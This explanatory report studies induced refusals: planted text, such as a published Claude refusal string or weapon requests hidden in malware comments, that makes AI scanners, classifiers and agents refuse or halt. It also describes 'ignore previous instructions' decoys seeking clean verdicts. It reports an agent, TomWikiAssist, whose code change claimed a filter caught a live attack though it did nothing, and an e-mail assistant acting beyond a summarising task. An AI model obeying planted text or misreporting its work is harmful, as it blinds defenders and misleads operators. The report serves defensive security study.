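# Attacks that make an AI model refuse or halt across many services at once

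## What is an induced refusal, and how can it reach many services?

In an induced refusal, an attacker triggers a safeguard on a harmless request, and the person who made the request loses the service. Safeguards are mechanisms that make a model or service decline, stop or block when something looks harmful. Chat assistants, coding tools and automated agents rely on them. Companies build these products on large language models, which are AI systems that learn to predict text from very large collections of it. Many services can run on one model, so an attacker may be able to stop work in many places with the same piece of text.

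For example, suppose a software team has a language model check every new package for malware before anyone installs it. An attacker adds a comment to the top of a malicious file asking for help building a weapon. The comment has no effect when the program runs, but the model, or a filter around it, takes it for a forbidden request and refuses to continue, even though the team's own request to check the file was harmless. The scanner receives no analysis and records no finding, so the file enters the team's systems unexamined. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) and the security company ESET both report real malware containing this kind of text.

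A safeguard can fail by letting a harmful request through (a false negative) or by treating a harmless request as harmful (a false positive). False positives occur without any attacker, both in narrow filters, such as the one for weapons of mass destruction described in Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, and in deliberately broad ones, such as those described in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. An induced refusal is a false positive that somebody causes on purpose. The text, image or signal that sets it off is called the trigger. A trigger is called planted content when it sits in a web page, file or code comment where a model may read it on someone else's behalf.

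Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, put the attacker's goal in a formula. They treat the safeguard as a function *f* that returns 1 for an unsafe request and 0 for a safe one. A request joins the user's words, *m*ᵤ, to a template, *m*ₜ, the fixed text that an application wraps around them. The attacker either changes the template to *g*(*m*ₜ) or corrupts the safeguard itself, through poisoned training data, so that *f* becomes *f*′. The attack succeeds completely if, for every harmless prompt *m*ᵤ in a test set,

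*f*(*m*ᵤ ⊕ *m*ₜ) = 0 and *f*′(*m*ᵤ ⊕ *g*(*m*ₜ)) = 1,

where ⊕ stands for joining two texts. Every request passed before the attack and none passes after it. Real attacks fall short of "every", so researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmless requests that the safeguard refuses under attack.

### Why a model can take text for a request

A scanner can treat a comment inside a suspicious file as a request from the scanner's owner because it pastes the file directly after its instruction to the model ("you are a malware analyst, examine this file"). The model then processes both as one run of text.

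In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing the two attacks, as security specialists often do, makes prompt injection seem easier to fix than it is. SQL injection is an old attack in which a website's database runs a visitor's input as a command. Because a database engine handles commands and data differently, a programmer can guarantee that it never executes a customer's name. A language model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text it receives. Developers can mark some of that text as data, or train the model to give it less weight, but the model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever completely eliminate the vulnerability.

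Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a way to measure it. They take an instruction *s*, some data *d* and a short extra task *x*, and compare what a model *g* does when *x* stands among the data with what it does when *x* stands among the instructions:

sep(*g*) = E[ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ].

D measures how different the two sets of outputs are, and E is the average over many examples. A score of zero means that the position of the extra task makes no difference, so the model follows it wherever it appears. Outside researchers often cannot compute D, so they look for a word that shows the model has done the extra task. One test item asks the model to judge the mood of a paragraph about a failed product launch, and the paragraph ends with the question of what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder"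 appears in the output, the model has answered the question instead of treating it only as part of the text to be judged.

Over 9,160 such items, every model tested separated instructions from data poorly. In one example with no attacker, an e-mail assistant told only to summarise messages read one that asked its recipient to confirm receipt, and it made the call to send the confirmation. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier and their scores are no guide to current ones, but David C's argument does not depend on the scores.

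A trigger can also work when the main model doesn't mistake a file's content for a request. Many providers run a separate model, a safety classifier, that checks the input or output and blocks what it classifies as unsafe. Dangerous content in a file can set off this classifier. Cohen saw some responses in which the model had already pointed out the obfuscated code and the planted text before a refusal replaced its unfinished analysis. Cohen's advice to mark the file off as data is sensible when the model might mistake the content for a request, but it would not obviously have helped here, because the model had interpreted the file correctly.

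### Where a service can stop

A service can stop at six points, which differ in who controls them and how many services they affect at once. In the table, the provider is the company that runs the model, and the deployer is the company or person that builds a service on it.

| Point of stopping | Who controls it | Which services share it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Provider, through training | All services on that model version, unless a deployer retrains its copy |
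| Safety classifier | Usually the provider; the deployer if it adds one | Services whose route to the model passes through that classifier |
| Agent's stopping rule | Deployer, or the maker of the agent software | Services with the same agent software and settings |
| Handling of a refusal | Deployer | One service, or many that keep the same default |
| Account enforcement | Provider | Everything that runs on one customer's account |
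| Withdrawal of the model | Provider | All services that call the model through that provider |

Trained refusals come from the model itself. Developers reward it during training for declining harmful requests, and the habit becomes part of the model. Such a refusal usually arrives as an ordinary sentence, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, so a deployer's software has to interpret the words to notice it. (A billing guide from Anthropic contradicts this: there, the model's own refusals carry the same machine-readable code as a classifier's.)

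Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists six Anthropic models with safety classifiers, from Claude Fable 5.1 down to the small Claude Haiku 5.5. The classifiers sort what they block into policy areas such as cyberattacks, biology and the development of competing AI models, and Anthropic acknowledges that benign work in each of these areas can trigger them. On the Fable models, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and material from connected applications, so text that somebody else wrote can cause a user's request to be blocked. Customers use these models through Anthropic's own interface, through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and in Anthropic's chat, coding and office products.

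Services that share a model may still use different classifiers, though. Anthropic updated its biology classifier for Fable on its own platforms in August 2026, with most of the cloud platforms to follow later. Cohen gave the same malicious file to several models. Gemini's safeguard blocked the answer when software called the model directly, but not in Gemini's chatbot. Claude refused by every route. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run copy of Qwen read the whole file and identified the malware.

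An agent, a system that takes actions as well as writing text, often has its own stopping rule. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which a second model, called a guardrail, reviews each proposed action together with what the agent has read so far. The guardrail returns "allow" or "block", and after a block the agent halts or makes a new plan. If the guardrail blocks an action by mistake, it can end a task that neither the main model nor the provider refused.

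The deployer largely decides what happens after a refusal. Software that calls Claude receives a classifier's refusal as a successful response with a special code, even inside a large batch of jobs, and Anthropic warns that monitoring based on error rates will miss it. The deployer can let the refusal stand or send the request to another model. It also has to remove the text that triggered the refusal from the conversation. Otherwise the refusals continue, and a single trigger can cause a halt, which stops the whole session.

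Account enforcement is slower and has wider effects. According to OpenAI's documentation on safety checks for GPT-5, the company classifies requests by risk, warns customers whose traffic repeatedly scores high, and cuts off the whole organisation's access if the traffic continues past a deadline, usually seven days. Deployers can limit the damage by attaching an optional identifier for each end user, which lets OpenAI block one person instead. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an entire organisation may temporarily lose access if it sends no identifiers. Intermediaries that forward requests to several providers can also pass these identifiers along, and Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

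Withdrawing a model has the widest reach. If a provider takes a model offline, every service that calls it through that provider stops or switches to another model, even if its deployer handles individual refusals well. Copies that deployers run on their own machines keep working.

### Jailbreaks and exhausted computing power

Most research on attacks against safeguards concerns jailbreaks, in which a user words a harmful request so that the safeguard misses it (a false negative). An induced refusal exploits false positives, in which the safeguard flags something harmless, and the attacker uses it to deny another person an answer rather than to get one.

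Lowering a safeguard's threshold for blocking catches more jailbreaks, but it also gives attackers more harmless-looking ways to cause a block. Cohen suggests that a year spent making a model more cautious gives attackers a more reliable off switch. That overstates the problem a little, because a more accurate classifier can reduce both missed jailbreaks and mistaken blocks. Greater caution without greater accuracy does have the effect Cohen describes.

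Induced refusals also differ from the usual way of overloading an AI service, which is to make it compute too much. OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of software risks, calls the underlying weakness "unbounded consumption". Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* (2025) defines this as a failure to limit how much users can make a model process, which can cause outages and large bills. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth place in OWASP's 2026 list.

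Zhou and colleagues studied a version of this attack aimed at guardrails. Their planted text makes the guardrail produce 13 to 63 times the normal amount of text while deliberating, across eight models. In one test, several agents shared a guardrail, and a single poisoned document occupied it for more than twelve minutes while the other agents waited about two minutes each. An induced refusal does not require long deliberation, because a classifier can refuse before the model writes anything. Capping the length of answers therefore does not prevent it.

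Both attacks leave the deployer with the same problem. If a guardrail times out or a model refuses, the system has an item that nothing has approved or rejected.

### Fail open and fail closed

A system that fails open lets such an item through. The code scanner from the opening case does this when it treats "no answer" as "nothing found". Olejnik, in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, describes how easily this can happen by accident. In some automated assessments the model selects which check to run next, so if it refuses at the start, no checks run, and the record can still look like that of a normal, finished assessment.

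A system that fails closed holds the item back. OpenAI recommends this for agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, so that an agent does not carry out an action if nobody is available to review it.

The same refusal therefore does different damage in different systems. Suppose two companies scan the same package and the planted comment makes both scanners refuse. The malware gets into the first company if its scanner fails open, and stays out of the second if its scanner fails closed. But anyone who can add such a comment to a legitimate package can then hold up the second company's software updates.

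Zhou and colleagues measured both outcomes on one web agent, using their slowing attack. The agent completed five of ten shopping tasks on a clean site. Under attack, the guardrail had a 30-second limit. When the system allowed any action the guardrail had not judged in time, the agent completed six tasks, and in one of them it filled in payment details and submitted the purchase without review. When the system blocked those actions instead, the agent completed three tasks, and the system stopped 34 of its 55 actions. Ten tasks are too few for exact comparisons, and the guardrail timed out rather than refused, but the deployer faces the same choice in either case.

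A deployer can avoid choosing between the two by sending the item to a different kind of check. Olejnik would mark it "assessment incomplete", and ESET says missing output should itself lead to further checks. Such checks already exist for malware. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, notes that conventional pattern matching and behavioural detection still work on these files, and that the trick mainly threatens pipelines that send files to a language model first.

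### What a mass effect requires

For planted content to stop many services at once, three conditions have to hold together.

For one trigger to work on many services, they must share a safeguard that reacts to it, usually because they run the same model. Cohen found differences between routes, so how much a shared model helps the attacker has to be measured.

A channel must also carry the trigger to many deployments (separate services or agent systems). Public web pages, popular software packages and widely used prompt templates could all do this. Zhou and colleagues point out that a poisoned file in a code repository stays there and affects later sessions, including those of other developers. A trigger in one private document reaches only the services that open that document, even if ten thousand others share the same safeguard.

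Finally, the deployers must handle the refusal in similar ways. Anthropic's own applications switch to another Claude model automatically after many blocks on Fable, but companies that call the model from their own software have to set this up themselves, and those that don't will all return the refusal to their users. Even with a fallback, the deployer gets the original refusal back if the second model has reached its usage cap. Anthropic tells customers to plan that capacity for the volume of refusals they expect, but a sudden wave of induced refusals is hard to plan for.

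To illustrate how the conditions combine with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 services run on one model and 50 of them read a planted page in a day. The safeguard fires in 40, and 30 of those recover by switching to another model. The other ten, 1% of the total, lose work. The attacker could disrupt far more services if all of them read the page or if their deployers had no fallback.

With account enforcement and model withdrawal, the provider's own decision stops the services, so the attacker doesn't need to deliver a trigger to each one. Misleading the provider once about a single customer or model would be enough.

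## What happened when a published test string made Claude stop?

Anthropic's 2025 documentation included a fixed string that made Claude refuse, so that developers could test how their software handles a refusal. In January 2026, people showed that the string also worked when Claude read it in content written by someone else. Anthropic had patched it by May 2026, according to Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, which credits the original research to a post by Austin Parker.

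Such a string was useful to developers because a safety classifier can cut off a reply partway through, leaving the application with a fragment of text and no message for the user. Without the string, a developer who wanted to test how an application handles this would have to write a prompt that broke Anthropic's rules and hope the classifier reacted the same way each time.

The security researcher Lizzie Moratti, who posts as morattisec, reported in January that Claude stopped when given a link to Anthropic's own documentation page and asked what it was, because the page it read contained the string. Moratti expected malware authors to put the string in their programs to prevent analysis, and thought it could also break scrapers that send what they collect to Claude.

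At least one software maker had already reacted. Peter Steinberger's Clawdbot, later renamed OpenClaw, is a personal assistant available through WhatsApp, Slack and other messaging services. A coding session published on Traces shows that on 21 January 2026 he changed it to break up the string in incoming prompts before sending them to Claude.

### How the string ended a reply

If an application passes Claude any material containing the string, such as a web page, a support ticket or an error log, the string enters the context, which is all the text the model processes for one reply. Anthropic's streaming classifier, which runs safety checks while the reply is being sent, then ends the reply. The application receives any words Claude had already produced and a code marking a refusal.

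At the time, the application received only the refusal code. Operators couldn't tell from it whether a user had asked for something dangerous or a web page had contained the test string. Anthropic told developers to supply their own message to the user, and charged for the output up to the point of refusal. In May 2026 the documentation, then titled *Streaming refusals*, no longer included the string but still described refusals that came without an explanation. According to the current version of Anthropic's page, refusals now come with a policy category and a short reason.

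The test string had the same effect whatever the rest of the prompt was about. An attacker could therefore stop a service built on Claude without knowing its instructions or purpose, as long as they could get the model to read a line of text. Alarming words can also set off a classifier, but Olejnik points out that the result then depends on the provider's policy and the surrounding text, so an attacker has to experiment.

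### Why the refusals continued

A language model keeps no memory of a conversation between requests, so the application stores the conversation and sends it again with each new message. Once the string was in a conversation, the application sent it again with every later message, and it could stop Claude each time.

Suppose an agent reads ten web pages and the fourth contains the string. The request that includes the fourth page fails. If the application keeps that page in the history, every later request also contains the string and fails, even though the remaining pages are harmless. Restarting the program doesn't help if it loads the same history. As with any other classifier refusal, the agent works again only after somebody deletes or rewrites the entry that contains the string.

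Frichette calls such an injection "sticky" and lists situations where it would matter. In a group chat, one participant could stop the assistant for everyone, because they all share one history. If a service uses Claude to check its users' conduct, a user could put the string in his own records to keep the check from finishing. Steinberger was also concerned with stored history. According to a comment in his code, the change was meant to keep the string from "poisoning session transcripts".

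### Blogs, a Wikipedia talk page and malware

Some website owners used the string to keep Claude away. Aphyr, a blogger who was getting a lot of spam written by language models, added it to every page of the blog. When Aphyr asked Claude about a page, the chat application paused the conversation and showed a notice that Claude Sonnet 4.5's safety filters had flagged it. A reader asked whether the string would also make Claude refuse to work on his code repositories, and Aphyr thought it probably would. In February 2026, the owner of another personal site, cerement (2026), posted the string too.

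The owners of these sites were protecting their own pages, but a Claude user who had asked about a blog lost the conversation as a result. This was an induced refusal as this report uses the term, regardless of the owners' motive.

The best-documented use of the string against a particular agent took place on Wikipedia in March 2026. An AI agent built on Claude had been writing and editing articles under the account name TomWikiAssist. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that volunteers recognised the writing as machine-made, and that the agent then disclosed what it was. An editor posted the string on the account's talk page, its public page for messages from other editors. The agent went silent, and another editor formally blocked the account.

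*The Refusal String Attack*, by clawtom on the agent's blog, describes the same events from the agent's side. A scheduled program fetched the talk page, and the session failed each time. Finding the cause took twelve hours. The logs showed usage policy violations and no errors, which suggested that the agent was doing something forbidden. Its operator therefore removed the Wikipedia task, but the sessions kept failing because the history saved from earlier runs already contained the string. He had to clear that history too, and he changed the software to replace the string before Claude received it.

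This account needs some caution because a language model wrote it. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) reports that the operator told the news site 404 Media he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience on Wikipedia. But the failure the account describes matches Anthropic's documentation, and The Wikipedian independently reports the silence. According to the blog, the search took a long time because sessions stopped without returning an error. Anthropic's interface did return a refusal code, so the agent's software presumably wasn't checking for it.

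About a week later, the agent was answering questions on its talk page, which blocked accounts can normally still edit, when an editor posted the string again. The agent carried on and drafted a complaint about the editors' conduct. Gizmodo writes that the string didn't work, and the agent's own post of 12 March, *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), reports no effect on its replies. Both descriptions fit the later attempt but leave out the earlier one. The Wikipedian reports that the editor searched the public record of code changes and found that the operator had altered the software between the two attempts.

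It is less certain which change protected the agent. On 13 March the agent's account proposed a filter for NanoClaw, the open-source software the agent ran on, in *fix(security): sanitize WebFetch/WebSearch output via PostToolUse hook* (2026). The account claimed that the filter had caught the string in a live attack. A reviewer found that the proposed version had no effect because it returned the cleaned text under labels that the surrounding software ignored, so Claude would have received the original. The operator's separate replacement of the string more likely protected the agent.

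The evidence that malware has used the technique is much weaker. Frichette's article lists it as "seen in the wild" and refers to malware under the title "Vibe reversing". The article gives no details of the program or its victims, and doesn't report whether any analysis failed.

### How far the string reached

Aphyr found that Claude often said it was downloading a page when it was using a stored copy shared with other users, so a string newly added to a website could take days to have any effect. Once the stored copy included the string, the cache could have helped an attacker, because everyone who asked about the page would have received that copy.

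Formatting also affected whether Claude stopped. In Aphyr's tests, Claude ignored the string in a page's headers and ordinary paragraphs, and stopped only when the page marked it as computer code. Another commenter on Aphyr's blog had put the string on several websites without the code marking and seen no effect. Aphyr doesn't give a reason. The tool that fetches pages may have changed some characters in ordinary text while simplifying the page, so the string no longer matched exactly.

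Later reports suggest that such strings do not always work. On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, one user wrote that Claude Opus 4.7 continued the conversation after receiving the string and could even repeat it. Another had seen puzzle writers for hacking competitions include refusal strings, with no effect on the models that contestants used. Both are isolated remarks that don't describe a method, and they may date from after the patch or concern models that handled the string differently. Anthropic's documentation also listed a similar string for testing a feature that hides parts of a model's reasoning, but that string did not work reliably when Frichette tried it on several models.

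The string worked only on Claude, and cerement knew of no equivalent for any other model. This was partly an advantage for an attacker, because a service that stopped after reading the string revealed that it ran on Claude. An attacker could have tested a hundred services this way, then prepared a different attack for the ones that used Claude.

Even with these limits, the same unmodified text stopped Claude in Anthropic's chat application, in its coding tool Claude Code and in an independent agent on Wikipedia. This is good evidence that many deployments share a trigger. It doesn't establish that all of them do, because nobody appears to have tested every way companies can buy access to Claude.

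There is no record of an outage across many services. The reported cases involve individual conversations and one agent, as one would expect when the string appeared on a few blogs and a talk page. The lack of reports doesn't rule out a wider outage, because an operator who knew his own system well needed half a day to find the cause, and others may have mistaken the same failure for a bug. But if the string had stopped many commercial services at once, their customers would probably have noticed, and someone would have connected the failures.

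The shared safeguard also made the repair easier. Steinberger and TomWikiAssist's operator each had to protect their own software, but Anthropic's patch removed the trigger even for deployers who didn't know the trigger existed.

### The EICAR test file

clawtom compares the refusal string to the EICAR test file, a long-standing antivirus tool. The file contains a harmless string that antivirus programs flag by design, so that people can check that a scanner works without handling a real virus. A Hacker News user thought of the e-mail equivalent, a standard text that spam filters are supposed to catch.

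All three have the same weakness. The scanner or filter reacts to the string no matter who put it there, so a string meant for testing one's own system also works on other people's. clawtom thinks the comparison is imperfect because people run the EICAR file on their own computers, while this string turned up on a talk page. That is a difference in how people have used the two strings, and someone could also leave the EICAR string in another person's files.

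A more important difference is how much work a false alarm stops. An antivirus program that flags a file can isolate that file and leave the others alone. Claude's classifier ended the whole reply and, when the history was stored, the replies after it, including work unrelated to the page the string came from.

Frichette considers the problem an integration risk, not a vulnerability in Claude itself, because a deployer could handle refusals properly and clean the input. This is true of the persistence, which depended on how each application kept its history. But Anthropic chose to let the test string work from anywhere in the context. A commenter on Aphyr's blog suggested that the company could accept the signal in the technical part of a request, which the deployer's software fills in, and ignore it in the text. That would have let developers keep testing while preventing web pages from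 triggering refusals.

### The OpenClaw reports

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code described behavior that seemed similar. Theo Brown posted a thread about it on X that drew a million views, according to MindStudio, a software vendor that blogs about AI tools. Brown wrote that Claude Code would either refuse a request or charge extra for it if a recent commit (a saved change to a code repository) mentioned OpenClaw inside a block of structured data.

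A Hacker News user tested this with an almost empty repository. He made one commit whose description contained a data label used by OpenClaw, started Claude Code and typed "hi". Claude Code disconnected at once, and his usage for the session jumped to 100% of the allowance. Another commenter explained that Claude Code looks at a repository's recent history, which is where it found the label.

Others got different results with the same steps. One was told in an error message that he had run out of "extra usage", which Anthropic bills separately from the subscription, but his session allowance did not jump. Another saw no refusal but later found that the single prompt had cost him $0.20 in extra usage. At least two people could not reproduce the problem, and one had managed an OpenClaw installation through Claude Code for weeks without trouble. Some commenters guessed that Anthropic had already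 switched the check off or applied it only to some customers.

The commenters also suggested that the safeguard was meant to enforce Anthropic's pricing. Anthropic sells subscriptions at a flat price, and an agent like OpenClaw that runs all day can use far more computing power than the subscription pays for. Anthropic would therefore want to detect OpenClaw's traffic and bill it separately, and a crude check might mistake a repository that only mentions OpenClaw for OpenClaw itself. If they are right, the safeguard was an account control and did not involve the safety classifiers.

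Anthropic's response is known mainly from a related case. MindStudio reports that a customer traced unexpected charges to a file name, hermes.md, in a recent commit message. Anthropic's support staff acknowledged the bug, calling it an "authentication routing issue", but refused a refund. The company reversed that decision after the story spread. The case makes it credible that text in a repository could change how Anthropic billed a request. It doesn't establish that OpenClaw's name had the same effect for the same reason, or that the refusals and the charges had the same cause. Replies to a comment by the Hacker News user trq_ mention other unexplained invoices, including one for $5, but add little evidence because those customers didn't identify a trigger.

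Several people in the Hacker News discussion quickly saw how someone could exploit such a check. A project that dislikes AI-written contributions could put the label into its history, and anyone who copied the project and opened it in Claude Code might lose the allowance for that session. One participant had already added Anthropic's refusal string to a public repository, without knowing whether it did anything. The OpenClaw results, by contrast, came from people experimenting on their own accounts.

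## Have attackers used induced refusals in real operations?

At least twice in 2026, attackers used malware containing text that could only affect a language model and was probably meant to make it refuse. One case was a campaign against software developers, and the other was an attack on a target in Ukraine. There is good evidence that attackers want to induce refusals, but very little that they have benefited from them. The security companies that examined the files don't report any scanner that missed the malware because of the text.

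### The Hades packages

The larger case was a supply-chain attack, in which attackers tamper with a component that other people use in their software. In June 2026, the attackers put malicious versions of packages on PyPI, a public collection of code for Python programmers. The malware searched for passwords and access keys on developers' computers and on the automated systems that build and publish software. It also spread by itself, using stolen keys to publish infected versions of other packages.

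SC Media says this malware, Hades, follows the pattern of Mini Shai-Hulud. Mini Shai-Hulud came from a group called TeamPCP and had reached both PyPI and npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. Another variant, Miasma, concentrated on npm. Hades is named after the Greek underworld because the attackers used mythological labels for the online folders where they collected stolen data.

Counts of the affected packages vary by source and date. The security company Socket first found 37 malicious files across 19 packages. Its report *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* adds 23 more files, for a total of 60 on PyPI and 471 in the whole campaign, including npm. *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (Raj, 2026), written for the security company Endor Labs, covers six packages that the attackers uploaded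 in under a minute on 8 June. StepSecurity, which protects automated build systems, lists seven. The larger totals overstate how often the attackers used the decoy text, because at least one package came without the file that contained it.

That file was a JavaScript program of more than 5 MB. According to Raj, its first 99 lines were a comment, and all the working code was on line 101. In the comment, the attackers pretended to lift the model's restrictions and then asked for help with biological and nuclear weapons. If a scanner passed the beginning of the file to a language model, the model would receive this request before any of the malicious code.

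The three companies interpret the comment differently. Socket thinks the attackers designed it to trigger refusals, though it also lists confusion and a premature verdict as possible results. Raj calls it padding that fills the part of the file AI tools see first. StepSecurity describes an instruction to ignore the code below and report the package as clean, which would be an attempt to get a false report rather than a refusal.

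Differences between packages can't fully explain these conflicting readings, since Raj and StepSecurity both discuss version 0.8.101 of a package called ensmallen. The comment was long enough to contain both a request for weapons and an instruction to report the file as clean. But Raj and StepSecurity also disagree about how that version started the malware. StepSecurity found the starting code in a Python file that Raj describes as unchanged from the legitimate package. At least one of them probably made a mistake or generalised from another package. Socket and Raj agree that the comment contained forbidden content, so a refusal was the likelier aim, though perhaps not the only one.

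Other parts of the malware suggest that its developers expected it to encounter AI tools. Raj found that it looked for access keys for coding assistants such as Claude, Codex and Gemini. StepSecurity reports that the malware searched for the settings files of 14 AI tools and changed them so that opening a project with an assistant could start it again.

Raj reports that an account the attackers controlled began to receive stolen data within 20 minutes of the uploads on 8 June. The theft isn't evidence that the decoy worked, because anyone who installed and used an infected package ran the malware, whether or not a scanner had read it. Endor Labs reported the six packages to PyPI, which had quarantined all of them within 30 minutes, so at least one defender found them quickly despite the decoy. Raj also points out that the attackers uploaded the Python packages with a JavaScript tool, an obvious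 warning sign that a defender could see without opening the file.

It is harder to tell whether any AI scanner resisted the decoy. Socket's report shows its own AI scanner flagging langchain-core-mcp, but that was the one package without the decoy file, so the example doesn't show that the decoy failed, as a reader of Schneier's blog wondered. Socket says the decoy could work on "naive" scanners but doesn't claim that it stopped anyone else's scanner. Tom's Hardware presents the trick as a success in its headline, *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, but says in the article only that it "might" stop cursory checks.

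Even without a confirmed success, the campaign matters for attacks on many services because a worm can distribute a trigger. Infected packages published with stolen keys would presumably contain the same comment, so it could reach scanners at many companies without further work by the attackers. The attackers would still have been trying to hide one program from each scanner. Stopping the scanners' other work would have been a side effect, and probably an unwelcome one, since a sudden outage attracts attention.

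### GuardBreaker

On 10 September 2026, ESET published a report on a simpler decoy in a script used by UAC-0099, a group it describes as aligned with Russia. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker. According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, UAC-0099 typically attacks transport and energy organisations. It has broken into targets' systems, checked that the targets were useful, and then passed them to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

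The evidence is a single script, which the group used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script was written to download and install MATCHBOIL, a program that then brings in more malware. The attackers had added a short comment asking for help with a nuclear weapon. Unlike the Hades comment, it wasn't written to look like a change to the model's instructions. ESET believes the attackers wanted a scanner's model to refuse when it read the comment, so that it would never reach the malicious code.

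ESET infers from the comment that UAC-0099 thought the target's defences might include an AI system. The group's other recent attacks give this some support. The malware in them checked whether the computer was running IDA or Wireshark, which analysts use to take software apart and to watch network traffic, so the group evidently considers who will examine its tools. But it may not have known how this target scanned files. A comment takes almost no effort to add, and an attacker could include one in every script in case a language model reads it.

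There is no sign that the attempt to induce a refusal worked. ESET doesn't report that the target used a scanner based on a language model, let alone that one refused. Defenders also had other ways to recognise the attack, since CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's cyberattack response team, had described the malware chain, including a version of MATCHBOIL, in July.

In Cohen's test, some models refused a malicious file and others read it to the end, so it is plausible that a comment of this kind would stop some scanners. But Cohen gave the file directly to the models, whereas a commercial scanner may remove comments first, split the file into pieces or run other checks alongside the model. Any of these could change the result.

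### Text that asks for a clean verdict

Attackers had tried to influence AI scanners before Hades, usually by asking for a favourable answer. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early malware sample containing text that told any model reading it to ignore its previous instructions. The text failed against the models Check Point tested, and the sample looked more like a prototype than a finished tool.

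An attacker who asks the model for a clean verdict is contradicting the scanner's owner, who has told it to look for malware, and developers train models to resist such instructions. Training helps an attacker who wants to induce a refusal, because developers want models to decline requests for help with a nuclear weapon. But a refusal is less useful to the attacker than a false "clean", which looks like a normal result, because the scanner's owner can notice that a verdict is missing.

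The largest collection of such files comes from Talos, Cisco's security research group. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes 84 samples from four malware families, which Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026. Neither Hades nor the UAC-0099 script appears by name among the four. The oldest family, FRUITSHELL, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its author added a comment falsely telling AI systems that the file was harmless, generated prime numbers and needed no analysis. The author therefore wanted AI systems to judge the file safe or skip the analysis, and didn't use forbidden content to achieve this.

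Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four different attackers. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports a similar history for a text that may be the same comment. Talos traced that text to an instructor who teaches people to test security with authorised attacks, then found it in unrelated malware within a year of its first confirmed criminal use. A weapons decoy would be just as easy to copy. An exact copy would also be easy to find, because defenders can search for the same words.

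Fetterman reports that the best techniques produced an outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. *Making sure the checks get printed* (Cadieux, 2026), in Talos's newsletter, gives the same figure for the techniques in general. If Fetterman's narrower wording is right, an ordinary technique succeeded in less than 35% of runs.

The figure counts outcomes in the attacker's favour, which could be false "clean" results or missing answers. Cadieux writes that the text steered the model's "verdict", which fits a wrong answer better than a refusal. The figure therefore doesn't show that a weapons decoy stops about a third of scanners.

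An average like this also doesn't show how failures would be spread across services. Suppose ten companies scan the same file. If every model fails about a third of the time, three or four of the companies let the file through, whichever models they use. If one model always fails and the others never do, every company that uses the weak model lets the file through. Cadieux mentions that some attackers now use "template spraying" to try to trick specific language models, so they evidently expect the choice of model to matter.

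Not all the attackers in Talos's collection rely on the text aimed at AI scanners. Cadieux reports that MANTLEMAZE, another of the four families, also switches off security software on the victim's computer by abusing flawed drivers, the programs that let an operating system control hardware. The text takes little effort to add, and this malware is dangerous without it.

### Cloudflare's experiment

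Cloudflare, which runs websites and small programs for its customers, measured the effect of false reassurance in more detail. In March 2026, its researchers found customers' scripts for disguising internet traffic that contained thousands of repeated lines, in several languages, assuring AI systems that the code was safe. Cloudflare (2026) then took 100 scripts it knew were malicious or abusive and added varying numbers of such comments at random places in the code. It asked seven models to judge the resulting scripts, making a total of 18,400 calls.

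An earlier round of 2,700 calls had used short extracts with all the comments at the top. There the comments mostly backfired and made the models more suspicious. The larger experiment gave more mixed results:

| Scripts | Share that the models flagged as malicious |
|---|---|
| Average baseline | 67.3% |
| Comments under 1% of the file | 53.3% |
| Comments over 25% of the file | 99% |
| Files under 500 KB | Nearly 100% |
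| Files over 3 MB, with or without comments | 12–18% |

Cloudflare concludes that a few comments can nudge a model towards "benign", while many make the attack easier to detect. File size weakens this comparison because it affects the share of comments. Twenty comments are less than 1% of a large script but may be more than a quarter of a tiny one. The models caught nearly all the small files and missed most of the large ones, so size could explain part of the difference between the 53.3% and 99% detection rates.

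The results for individual models are better evidence that the comments had some effect. One of the cheaper models flagged 90% of the scripts when they had no added comments, but only 67% when they had as few as 20. A more advanced model's detection rate hardly changed with small numbers of comments, but rose from 67% to 76% with 1,000. Another of the cheaper models became 14 percentage points more likely to flag a script when the comments were in Russian. Text that helps an attacker evade one model can therefore make another more likely to flag the script.

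Cloudflare's experiment doesn't measure refusals, and its method would have hidden some of them. When Cloudflare compared files by their share of comments, it excluded replies that didn't follow the required format. This makes sense in a study of wrong verdicts, but refusals would often break the format too. If someone tested the GuardBreaker comment with the same rule, the calls in which the decoy caused a refusal could be excluded, and the scanner's detection rate might look unchanged.

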